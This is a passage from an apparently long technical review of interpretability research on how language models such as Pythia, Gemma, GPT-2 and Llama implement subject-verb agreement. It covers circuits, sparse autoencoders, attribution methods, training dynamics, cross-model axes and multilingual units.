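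The circuit also starts after the first feed-forward layer. Averaging out that layer at the subject made the right verb much less probable, but doing the same in layer 5 had almost no effect. Yao and colleagues think the first layer may build the number feature, which the circuit then only moves. They also excluded the subject's attention to itself, but averaging that out reduced the agreement gap by only 1.5%.

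### Comparison with a circuit in GPT-2

*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* describes a circuit that looks very different and contains only attention heads. Its author used patching to rank all 144 heads of the small GPT-2, then added them to the circuit one at a time, giving the heads outside it values from other, randomly chosen prompts. With 12 heads in the circuit, the model chose "walks" over "walk" after "Alice" 65% of the time, compared with 70% for the whole model.

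This is weak evidence of an agreement mechanism, because the right answer in this test is always singular and a simple preference for "walks" would score well. For plural subjects such as "Alice and Bob", the expanded circuit had 23 heads but was right only 53% of the time, compared with 88% for the whole model. The most complex prompts needed 125 heads to reach 80% accuracy. The author suspects that the search missed heads that work only in combination, and that feed-forward layers also contribute. The circuits in Gemma and Pythia support the second suspicion, because both contain neurons that convert the subject's number into a preference for a verb.

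GPT-2 small may also be a poor model for this purpose. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which compared methods for finding circuits, describes agreement as hard for small models. It kept only the 198 inputs on which GPT-2 small clearly favoured the right verb. A circuit found on inputs selected this way describes how the model succeeds and may not explain its mistakes.

All three accounts place the most important head late in the network, in layer 13 of Gemma's 18, layer 13 of Pythia's 16, and the last of GPT-2's 12. The accounts of Gemma and Pythia also agree that one head carries most of the number signal to the verb, that this signal lies along a single direction, and that a few later neurons use it to choose the verb. Both models also have components that oppose the right choice. The main head is number 7 of layer 13 in both models, but this is a coincidence because head numbers have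 no meaning across models.

None of these circuits explains how the model picks the subject's number over an attractor's. Patching reveals only components that respond to the difference between two inputs, and these pairs differ in the subject's number. The attractor, "cabinet", is the same in both sentences, so the components that keep its number from affecting the verb can go unnoticed. To find them, a researcher would need pairs that change which noun is the subject but keep each noun's number the same. Ravfogel and colleagues came close when they altered BERT's information about clauses, which made the model more likely to choose a verb that agreed with the wrong noun. But they changed whole vectors and did not identify the heads or neurons involved.

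## Which units to build a circuit from

The circuits in Gemma and Pythia-1b include individual neurons. Until recently, most researchers considered neurons poor units for explaining a language model, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated inputs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron with positive values on words that start with a capital letter and negative values on many other words that have nothing obvious in common. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If one of them turned up in an agreement circuit, it would be hard to say what it contributes.

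The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more properties than it has neurons, so the properties have to share neurons. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina created this situation on purpose in *Sparse Transformer* (2026). They first trained a small model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer could be active at once. The neurons they inspected each had a clear meaning, such as loud noises. They then trained a more compact layer to imitate one of these layers, and each neuron in the copy combined about 150 of the original ones.

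### Splitting a vector into features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Solinsky and Pakhomov used to find number features, are an attempt to undo this mixing. In full, an SAE writes a vector x from inside the model as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each v is a unit vector in a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's activation. The vector b is constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the features don't capture. The vector for "keys" might be 3 times the direction of a plural-noun feature, plus 2 times the direction of a metal-object feature, plus b and some error.

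Marks and colleagues trained their SAEs to minimise

length of ε + 0.1 × (f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features with small activations. The researchers trained 19 SAEs for Pythia-70M, one for the word embeddings and three for each of the six layers (attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream). The vectors have 512 entries, and each SAE has 64 times as many features, or 32,768. Reconstruction errors still accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the vectors, so the researchers treated each error term, like each feature, as a possible unit of a circuit.

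### Estimating the effect of every unit

To test whether features make better circuits than neurons, Marks and colleagues adapted four types of sentence from Finlayson and colleagues.

| Sentence type | Example | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
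| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Each sentence has a partner in which only the subject's number differs, and the measure m is the logit difference between the two verb forms. Measuring every feature's effect on m with activation patching would take a separate run of the model for each feature, and the 19 SAEs have over 600,000 features at each word position.

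Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once:

estimated effect = (a(partner) − a(original)) × ∂m/∂a,

where a is a unit's activation and ∂m/∂a is the slope of m with respect to a, measured on the original sentence. Running the model on each sentence gives the activations, and a single backward pass, the computation used in training, gives the slope for every unit.

The formula assumes that the slope stays the same between the two activations. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 in the original sentence and 4 in its partner. The logit difference stays constant until the activation passes 1, and then rises by 1 for each further point. The true effect is 3, but attribution patching estimates it as 0 because the slope is zero at the original activation.

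Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the slopes at several points between the two activations. Of ten evenly spaced points (4.0, 3.6 and so on down to 0.4), eight have a slope of 1 and two have a slope of 0. The average slope is 0.8, so the estimate is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Marks and colleagues used ten points because the simpler formula underestimated effects in the earliest part of the network.

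### Faithfulness and completeness

The circuit consists of all units whose estimated effect exceeds a chosen threshold. Two scores measure its quality:

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

completeness = (m(all but circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

For "circuit only", the researchers set every unit outside the circuit to its average value. For "all but circuit", they set every unit inside the circuit to its average, and for "none", they set every unit in the model to its average. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the full model and 0.2 with every unit averaged. If it is 2.3 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 2.1/2.8 = 0.75. If it is 0.9 with only the circuit averaged, completeness is 0.7/2.8 = 0.25.

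A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Both scores are necessary because, if a model has two redundant routes, a circuit with just one of them can have a faithfulness of 1 even though its completeness is also 1. Korznikov and colleagues note that faithfulness can exceed 1 when the units left out of the circuit, such as the anti-agreement neurons in Pythia-1b, on balance push the model away from the right answer.

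The necessity score that Yao and colleagues use equals 1 minus completeness if averaging every unit leaves no preference for either verb. In that case, their circuit's necessity of 78% corresponds to a completeness of 0.22. They chose sufficiency over faithfulness because "everything outside the circuit" is hard to define when testing a single head or neuron.

### The first result: features beat neurons

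Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 features were enough to reproduce most of Pythia-70M's agreement behaviour on new sentences, while it took about 1,500 neurons to reproduce half of it. Averaging out a few features eliminated the behaviour, but hundreds of neurons had to be averaged out to do the same. They measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because units in the earliest layers respond to specific words and the test sentences contained different words.

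The error terms make this comparison hard to interpret. Each is an unexplained vector of 512 numbers, yet it counts as one unit, just as a single neuron does. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model, while removing those of the attention and feed-forward outputs did less damage.

People also found the features easier to understand than the neurons. They rated interpretability from 0 to 100, and the features most important for agreement across a relative clause averaged 62, compared with 30 for the most important neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They often described a feature by its topic and missed grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns". Marks and colleagues also used features to remove unwanted cues from a classifier, a method they call SHIFT.

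They labelled every feature in an 86-unit circuit for agreement across a relative clause. Some features detect the subject's number and directly promote matching verbs. Others become active at the start of the relative clause. Attention then moves information about the subject's number from there to the last word, where further features promote singular or plural verbs. The circuit for prepositional phrases shares over 85% of its features with this one, so Pythia-70M handles the two constructions in much the same way. This is further evidence for a shared mechanism, but the circuits for the other two sentence types overlapped less with it.

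The labelled circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to keep the number of labels manageable.

The features at the start of the clause don't explain how the model tells the subject from an attractor. As in the Gemma and Pythia-1b experiments, the paired sentences differ only in the subject's number, so the method finds only units that respond to that number. These features may reflect number information moving to a nearby word, as in BERT and Pythia-1b.

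### The correction

Marks and colleagues used "neurons" to mean single entries of the attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual stream. They did not test the feed-forward hidden units, measured just after the nonlinearity, which are the neurons most likely to have a meaning of their own.

Suppose only one hidden neuron is active, with an activation of 2 and output weights of (0.5, −0.4, 0.3). The feed-forward output is then (1.0, −0.8, 0.6), so a signal that occupied one unit after the nonlinearity now occupies three. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 entries, so a circuit built from output entries can need many units to capture the signal from a single neuron.

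*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by a team from Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, reran the benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B with both kinds of unit. Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries with similar scores. The team attributes this to the nonlinearity, which acts on each hidden neuron separately and so encourages individual neurons to take on distinct roles. Output entries are under no comparable pressure, so the earlier baseline, which compared them with features that an SAE had learned to separate, was an unfair test of neurons.

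Circuits built from hidden neurons still had to be somewhat larger than those built from SAE features. The Transluce team closed this gap by replacing integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP). *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as attribution patching with a more reliable coefficient in place of the slope. In the backward pass, RelP treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by the factor that the step applied to this input.

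Normalisation rescales a transformer's residual stream before each attention or feed-forward layer, so doubling the whole vector barely changes what comes next. The slope in that direction is therefore close to zero, and a slope-based method can give the vector almost no credit even though everything that follows depends on it. Holding the scaling factor fixed when computing the slope restores the credit.

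Llama's neurons, like Gemma's, multiply two values, so they need another adjustment. If the values are 2 and 3, the activation is 6, but multiplying each value by its slope gives 6 twice, or 12 in total. RelP halves each contribution so that they add up to 6.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked the estimates from attribution patching and RelP against real activation patching on a different task, in which the model must name the person who receives an object. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

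With RelP, about 200 hidden neurons in Llama gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement benchmark, which is about as compact as the SAE circuits. RelP needed one backward pass instead of ten. The neurons kept their advantage over output entries when the team searched for circuits using the original sentences without their partners. This matters for other behaviours, because researchers often can't construct such neat pairs.

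### Why the error could be found

The correction was possible because the benchmark is public and takes little compute to run. Marks and colleagues released their code, sentences and SAEs, and the Transluce team built on that code. For each sentence type, searching for a circuit uses 300 pairs and testing it uses 40. The scores come from logit differences, so researchers can compare two methods without first agreeing on whether an explanation is convincing.

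Reusing the same test also helps to separate the effects of the two changes. Before the Llama experiments, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had applied RelP to three of the four sentence types with the same model and SAEs and the old definition of a neuron. They still found that about 100 features explained most of the behaviour and about 1,500 neurons explained half. The better attribution method therefore did not overturn the original result on its own, and the choice of where to measure neurons mattered more.

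The Transluce team compared both kinds of unit within Llama, so their use of a different model does not explain the hundredfold difference. They found a similar difference in two Gemma 2 models. Hidden neurons also work well in the Pythia family, where Yao and colleagues needed only 18 of them and one attention head.

The benchmark compares the size of circuits, not how easy they are to understand. Two hundred neurons are too many to understand easily, and they don't include the attention heads that carry grammatical number to the verb. When the team also limited the connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed a faithfulness of 0.8.

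Some of the neurons do have a clear grammatical role. One in layer 17 has positive activations on plural nouns in several languages. However, the automatic description of those activations mentions words for qualities or categories, so automatic descriptions can miss grammar just as the human raters did.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied how neurons relate to the features learned by transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. In the late layers of four Gemma models, between 58 and 83% of feature activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron. Features without such a match varied more from one training run to another.

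At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but over their full range neurons were harder to interpret. Learned features were much better at representing specific things, such as particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Grammatical number is a common and very general property, so it may suit neurons unusually well. A circuit for a narrower concept might need learned features.

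### Massive activations

Another problem in choosing features from an SAE comes from massive activations, a few extremely large values that many language models produce at certain word positions, often the first. These values can make the activation vectors vary mostly along one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that this direction accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

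A simplified example shows how this misleads an SAE. Suppose a vector is (100, 0), with the dominant direction along the first entry. The feature (1, 0) can reproduce it alone with an activation of 100. The features (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also reproduce it together, with activations of about 83 each, because their second entries cancel.

Many recent SAEs limit only the number of active features, so training does not favor the single feature over a combination of two, and different training runs can produce different combinations. If a researcher removes one of the two features, nothing cancels the second entry of the other, and the model receives a badly distorted vector. The removed feature then seems very important even though it has no meaning of its own.

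In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second SAE trained on the same data, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The dominant direction also hides errors, because an SAE can score well by reproducing that direction and little else. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

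Marks and colleagues' agreement circuits probably avoid this problem, because their training penalised the sum of the activations, which is lower for the single feature in the example (100) than for the pair (about 167). When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with such a penalty, 95 to 100% of the most important features reappeared in other runs.

For SAEs without the penalty, they propose two remedies. One is to leave features that point partly along the dominant direction out of the ranking. The other is to remove that direction from the vectors before training the SAE and add it back afterwards.

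They tested both on agreement. From the 50 most important features in each ranking, they picked the five that best changed the verb and replaced their values with those from a sentence whose subject had the other number. An edit succeeded if the model switched between "is" and "are". As a control, they copied values from a sentence in which only a noun other than the subject had changed, and the verb had to stay the same. The table shows the success rate in percent.

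| Model | Original ranking | Features along the dominant direction left out | SAE trained without the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 31.9 | 37.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.1 |

Changing the ranking doesn't change the SAE, so the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen already contained the useful number features, but the original ranking left them out of the top 50. Gemma-2-2B did equally well in all three conditions, presumably because its dominant direction accounts for less of the variance (78%).

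Most edits still failed in the other models, partly because they were too weak. When Delisle and Tan used the corrected ranking and doubled the change in the features' values, the success rate rose to 49% in GPT-2, 73% in Pythia-1.4B and 47% in Qwen. Editing one feature worked almost as well as editing five, which fits the earlier finding that most of the number information lies along a single direction.

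## How the mechanism forms in training and how far models and languages share it

The circuits in Gemma and Pythia-1b were each found in one model at the end of its training. To learn how widely such findings hold, researchers compare different models, or the same model at different stages of training, but they don't all compare the same thing. Two models share a behaviour if they choose the same verb forms. They share an algorithm if they reach that choice through the same steps, and an encoding if they represent singular and plural along the same direction or scale. They share components only if the same heads and neurons carry out the steps. A model's components can change while its behaviour stays the same.

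### Agreement comes early, and its mechanism keeps changing

Yao and colleagues tested Pythia-1b and ten runs of the smaller Pythia-410m at different points in training, using checkpoints (copies of each model) that the developers had saved along the way. A model passed a test item only if it got both sentences of a minimal pair right, so always answering "is" would score 0% instead of 50%. Through step 512 of 143,000, the models always preferred the singular form, and each passed less than 2% of the items. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, Pythia-1b passed 99.0% and the median 410m run passed 96.9%.

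Performance then stayed roughly level. At the end of training, the two figures were slightly lower, at 94.8% and 91.7%, while the average logit difference was slightly higher. The errors at the final checkpoint came from sentences with an attractor.

Yao and colleagues then asked how many neurons at the subject's position the behaviour depends on. At each checkpoint they ranked the neurons there with RelP and tested the top k together. Their measure, k50, is the smallest k for which necessity and sufficiency are both at least 50%. Testing every k would take too long, so they tested only powers of two and interpolated between them on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the top 16 neurons have a necessity of 45% and a sufficiency of 60%, and the top 32 have 55% and 70%, k50 is about 23.

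The table shows k50 for Pythia-1b and four of the ten 410m runs.

| Model | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| 410m, run 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| 410m, run 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| 410m, run 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| 410m, run 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

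Excluding runs 3 and 4, the median k50 for the 410m models fell from about 470 neurons at step 2,000 to 14 at the end of training. Most of the drop came before step 18,000, and after that k50 rose again in some runs, including run 9.

Runs 3 and 4 broke the pattern. Both had a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's prediction error, at around step 83,000 in run 3 and step 123,000 in run 4, and k50 jumped at the same time. Both also replaced nearly all their leading neurons. Of the neurons from step 50,000, run 3 kept none of its 12 and run 4 kept 1 of its 35, whereas in run 9, where k50 also rose, 34 of the 36 were still among the final 58. Run 3 never lost its ability to make verbs agree, so it clearly shows that one model can produce the same behaviour with an entirely different set of leading neurons. Run 4 lost much of the ability and learned it again, but training ended before the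 number of leading neurons could fall again.

k50 counts only neurons at the subject. When Yao and colleagues raised the threshold to 70%, the count for Pythia-1b went up again at the last checkpoint, probably because the final circuit also relies on neurons at the last word. A falling k50 therefore means that the signal at the subject has become concentrated in fewer neurons, which is not quite the same as the whole mechanism getting smaller.

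The attention heads that carry grammatical number to the last word also changed during training. In Pythia-1b at step 2,000, head 7 of layer 15 contributed most, with 49% on the lower of its two scores, followed by head 2 of the same layer with 31%. Head 7 of layer 13, which carries the signal in the final 18-neuron circuit, was not yet among the top five. It ranked first by step 18,000 and ended training at 67%, while head 7 of layer 15 fell to 4%. The top head also changed in six of the ten 410m runs, and the top three changed in all ten. In every run the final top head was in the last third of the network, but its exact position was unpredictable.

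Many of the neurons remained part of the mechanism during training but came to work through a different attention head. To see which head a neuron at the subject works through, Yao and colleagues swapped the neuron's value, measured the effect on the verb, and repeated the swap while holding one head's input from the subject fixed. Whatever part of the effect disappeared must have passed through that head. Most of the important neurons in Pythia-1b worked through the head in layer 15 early in training and through the one in layer 13 by the end.

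Why this happens is unknown. Yao and colleagues suggest that the first circuit forms by chance out of useful features, and then helps a more specialised one to form. They compare the process to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later switches to a general solution. The comparison is loose, since the Pythia models already handled nearly all the test sentences at step 2,000, long before the later circuit took over.

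### Two shortcuts before the rule

The models always choose the singular at step 512 but are nearly always right by step 2,000. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* examined this period in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each size. It measured accuracy separately for each combination of singular and plural subjects and attractors, and found three phases.

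In the first phase, the models prefer whichever form of a verb is more frequent in the training text. For "be" this is "is", but for other verbs it is the plural, because a plural form such as "admire" also follows "to" or "will". In the second phase, which for "be" begins somewhere between steps 128 and 512, the models follow the noun just before the verb. They start to get "the athletes near the bikes are" right, fail on "the athletes near the bike are", and begin to make mistakes on "the athlete near the bikes is", which they previously got right. In the third phase, accuracy rises in all conditions.

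Average accuracy would not show the change from the first phase to the second. Both shortcuts score 50% on a balanced set of sentences with a second noun, so gains on some sentences cancel losses on others.

The timing for longer verbs supports this account. In these models' vocabulary, "admire" is one token and "admires" is two, so a model has to look back two tokens instead of one to connect the ending of "admires" with the noun before it. The nearest-noun phase came later for such verbs. Earlier research found that transformers first match the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, then of triples, which would produce the same order. But the researchers call their own analysis exploratory and leave open whether the models track fixed sequences or learn to use more and more context.

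Neither shortcut needs a head that retrieves the subject's number from several words back. Such heads appear soon afterwards. In Pythia-1b, the two heads in layer 15 already carried the subject's number by step 1,000. The earliest behavioural tests were designed to rule out these same shortcuts, so they target strategies that models actually use during training.

### What a stable algorithm means

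Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, had earlier reported that a model's components can change during training while the algorithm they carry out stays the same. They traced circuits for four tasks, including agreement, through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits were made up of whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, so the analysis could not detect changes among neurons.

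The evidence for a stable algorithm comes from indirect object identification, another of the four tasks. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others move this information to the last word, where a third group copies the name that was not repeated. In Pythia-160m, one head in this third group began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads replaced it.

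Tigges and colleagues tested whether the three steps survived such replacements by measuring how much each step depended on heads of the expected type. They divided the effect of disabling those heads by the effect of disabling everything that could feed the next step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the ratio generally stayed above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the prediction. This is good evidence that the algorithm is stable for this task.

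For agreement, they measured only performance and the size and overlap of circuits. Larger models had larger circuits (a correlation of 0.72), and the parts of those circuits changed less over time. Pythia-70m, the size that Marks and colleagues used for their feature circuits, became worse at agreement late in training. Yao and colleagues cite the finding of a stable algorithm as if it covered all four tasks, but nobody had tested it on agreement.

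Whether agreement would pass depends on how much detail one includes in describing its algorithm. Pythia-1b carries number from the subject to the last word at every checkpoint from step 1,000 on, but any working mechanism has to do that. The route changed during training. The early heads in layer 15 took number almost entirely from the subject, whereas the head that replaced them also came to take a good part of it from the preposition, where other components had already copied it. Yao and colleagues' measurements establish this change, but whether the result is a different algorithm or the same one with an extra step is a matter of definition.

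### One axis in six models

Heads and neurons differ between models, so comparing them directly makes little sense. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) instead looks for an "algorithmic core", a small subspace that is necessary and sufficient for a task and that recurs in independently trained models. In a preliminary experiment, he trained three tiny transformers on the same artificial sequences and found a three-dimensional core in each. The cores were almost orthogonal to one another, but the values along them matched almost perfectly across models, so the models had encoded the same information in different directions.

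For agreement, he measured the models' preference for plural verbs as

f = [logit(are) + logit(were)] − [logit(is) + logit(was)].

For each prompt he recorded the vector at the last word and the slope of f with respect to each of its entries. A direction belongs to the core if the vectors vary along it and f responds to that variation. In the simple case where the slopes w are the same for every prompt, the core is a single direction proportional to

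C × w,

where C is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary and vary together. In real models the slopes differ between prompts. Schiffman therefore multiplies the matrix of all the vectors by the matrix of all the slopes and takes the leading directions of the product.

Suppose a vector has three unrelated entries with variances of 100, 4 and 0, and f has slopes of 0, 1 and 2 with respect to them. The products of variance and slope are 0, 4 and 0, so the core lies along the second entry. PCA would choose the first entry, which varies most but doesn't affect the verb, and ranking by slope alone would choose the third, which would affect the verb if it varied but never does.

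Schiffman applied the method to 1,200 prompts, each with an attractor opposite in number to the subject. He used half to find the core and half to test it. In all six models, a single axis in a late layer stood out. He then kept only that axis, removed it, or flipped it. The score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen plural prompt produces a stronger preference for plural verbs than a randomly chosen singular one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfectly reversed agreement.

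| Model | Layer | Unchanged | Only the axis kept | Axis removed | Axis flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 12 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 22 of 24 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 of 32 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 of 42 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62 of 64 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

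Removing the axis brought the scores well below 0.5, the score expected if the axis held all the information about number. This is probably because the attractor's number remained and favored the wrong verb form, which would also explain why the models did better than normal when Schiffman kept only the axis.

The axes cannot be identical across models, since a vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small and 5,120 in Qwen2.5 32B. Schiffman compared where each model places the same prompts along its own axis. The positions correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 among the three GPT-2 models and at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. The correlations stayed positive after he removed the effects of the subject's and the attractor's number. These models share a scale, but a researcher has to find the axis again to use it in a new model.

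Even the shared scale may be a shallower similarity than it looks. The axes lie in the last few layers, where a prompt's position along the axis almost determines which verb the model prefers. Two models that prefer similar verbs after the same prompts would therefore have correlated positions, even if they arrived at those preferences in different ways, so the correlations are partly evidence of shared behaviour. The interventions are stronger evidence because they show, in each model separately, that one direction controls the verb. They also extend the earlier results on Pythia and Gemma to a model with 32 billion parameters.

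Indirect object identification depends on more than one dimension. Bringing the same six models close to chance on this task required removing cores at two word positions, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total.

Schiffman also reversed agreement while the models were writing. The intervention is

h′ = h − 2s[(h − μ) · q]q,

where q is the axis, μ is the average vector and s is the strength. With s = 1, this is the mirror-image reflection that Hao and Linzen used in BERT, but around the average vector instead of zero, so singular and plural no longer have to lie on opposite sides of zero.

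Before each new word, the procedure checks whether "is", "are", "was" or "were" is likely to come next. If not, it doesn't change the model. Otherwise it makes a small trial change and uses the effect to calculate how strong the real change must be. For example, if the preference for plural is 2.0 and a trial change of strength s = 0.1 lowers it to 1.6, each unit of s lowers it by 4. Lowering the preference to −0.5, just past the point where it switches to singular, therefore requires an s of 2.5/4, or about 0.63.

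All six models then produced ungrammatical text. GPT-2 Medium continued the opening of the American Declaration of Independence with "that all men is created equal, that they is endowed". Llama wrote "artificial intelligence have already made great strides", although "has" and "have" were not among the four verb forms Schiffman used to find the axis. He concludes that the axis encodes grammatical number in general. The sample passages support this for a second verb but don't show how often the reversal works.

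### Shared units across constructions and languages

Within one model, researchers can test whether the same components handle different sentences or languages. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* did this for multilingual BERT and XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts the next word, using sentences in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. It ranked neurons by their indirect effects, as Finlayson and colleagues had done, and compared the top 30 for each construction and language.

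The neuron lists for different English constructions overlapped substantially in both models. They barely overlapped with the lists for two control tasks, completing common word pairs such as "coaxial cable" and matching nouns with typical adjectives, so the shared neurons are not just general word predictors.

The overlap across languages was much smaller. In XGLM, it was above chance for every pair of constructions but no larger for the same construction than for different ones, which suggests that a few neurons handle agreement in general. In multilingual BERT, it was mostly indistinguishable from chance. Even in XGLM, most of the top neurons were language-specific. These results are compatible with the direction that English and Spanish share in Gemma, because a model can have a shared signal alongside many language-specific ones.

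These "neurons" also differ from the hidden units in the later circuits because they are entries in the word embeddings and layer outputs. Multilingual BERT has 9,984 of them, with 768 in its word embeddings and 768 in the output of each of its 12 layers. In Llama, circuits built from such entries needed far more units than circuits built from hidden units. This may be why, for agreement across a relative clause, almost every additional group of neurons increased the effect in XGLM, while 18 hidden neurons and one head were enough for most of the effect in Pythia-1b.

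Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, made a much broader comparison, covering all 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP and seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They borrowed their method from brain imaging, where researchers find the areas that respond to faces by comparing responses to faces and to other objects. They treated each entry of each layer's output as a unit and tested whether its absolute value at the last word was larger for grammatical sentences than for their ungrammatical partners. They kept the 1% of units with the clearest difference, which is about 870 units in Gemma 3 4B.

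The selection was reliable. Selecting units separately on each half of the sentences for a phenomenon gave 63 to 95% of the same units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% for random choices. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on the phenomenon by 7.6 percentage points on average, against 1.7 for random units. But the drop was 20.9 points in Gemma, 12.7 in Mistral and only 0.8 in DeepSeek, so in some models the selected units matter little.

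The three kinds of agreement in BLiMP shared more units with one another than with other phenomena. The table gives the average overlap in percent.

| Kind of agreement | Example | With tests of the same kind | With other kinds of agreement | With other phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | these books | 69 | 22 | 8 |
| Subject and verb | the keys are | 40 | 23 | 7 |
| Pronoun and antecedent | the girls saw themselves | 23 | 15 | 6 |

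Most other categories that linguists use, such as quantifiers or irregular forms, showed no such grouping. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category for these models, but one of their controls weakens this conclusion. For the control, they selected units that respond when a noun or verb is replaced by another that is equally common and grammatical but changes the meaning. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, not far below the 15 to 23% overlap between units for different kinds of agreement. Part of the overlap between kinds of agreement may therefore come from a general response to unexpected words.

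The method also measures a different stage from the circuit studies, comparing the models' states at the end of a complete sentence, after the right or wrong verb has appeared. A unit could react strongly to an agreement error without helping to predict the verb beforehand. The ablations address this only partly, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues call their analyses mainly correlational.

They tested other languages only in Gemma 3 4B. Its units for Russian agreement overlapped with those for English agreement by 10% on average, compared with about 5% for other English phenomena. The overlap for Chinese was 2%, barely above chance. But Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects, so the Chinese sentences tested pronouns and the classifiers that link numerals to nouns.

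A fairer comparison uses subject-verb agreement alone, which the MultiBLiMP benchmark covers in 90 languages. Overlap ranged from 72% between Czech and Serbo-Croatian to zero between Tamil and Breton. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, overlap rose with grammatical similarity (rank correlation 0.46). Similar grammar may not be the cause, though, because languages such as Czech and Serbo-Croatian also share many words and endings, and Gemma could be responding to the same word pieces in both.

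## Where explanations of agreement fail

The circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1b has been tested unusually widely. Yao and colleagues found it using sentences with subjects like "the guard near the doctors", then looked for sentences on which it would fail.

### Sentences that the circuit does not fit

They altered the original template in six ways and measured the circuit's sufficiency each time, or how far swapping its values shifts the verb.

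| Change | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | the guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Adjective before the subject | the tall guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Adjective before the second noun | the guard near the tall doctors | 86% |
| Opening word | Apparently, the guard near the doctors | 81% |
| Opening phrase | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
| Two adjectives before the second noun | the guard near the respected senior doctors | 88% |
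| Adverb before the verb | the guard near the doctors often | 42% |

Adding the adverb "often" doesn't hurt the model's performance. Its average preference for the right verb is slightly stronger with the adverb (3.70) than without it (3.48). But swapping the circuit's values only lowered the preference to 0.56 in sentences with "often", whereas it reversed the preference in the original sentences. Much of the number information must therefore reach the verb through other components when "often" is present.

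Yao and colleagues suspect that the circuit's output neurons work only right after a noun phrase. That can't be the whole explanation, because "the guard that the doctor liked" ends in a verb and the circuit scored 80% on such sentences. They propose keeping the earlier part of the circuit and searching for other output neurons that work after adverbs, but leave this to later work. Their test on Wikipedia text could not have exposed the failure after adverbs, since none of its 80 sentences has a word like "often" before the verb.

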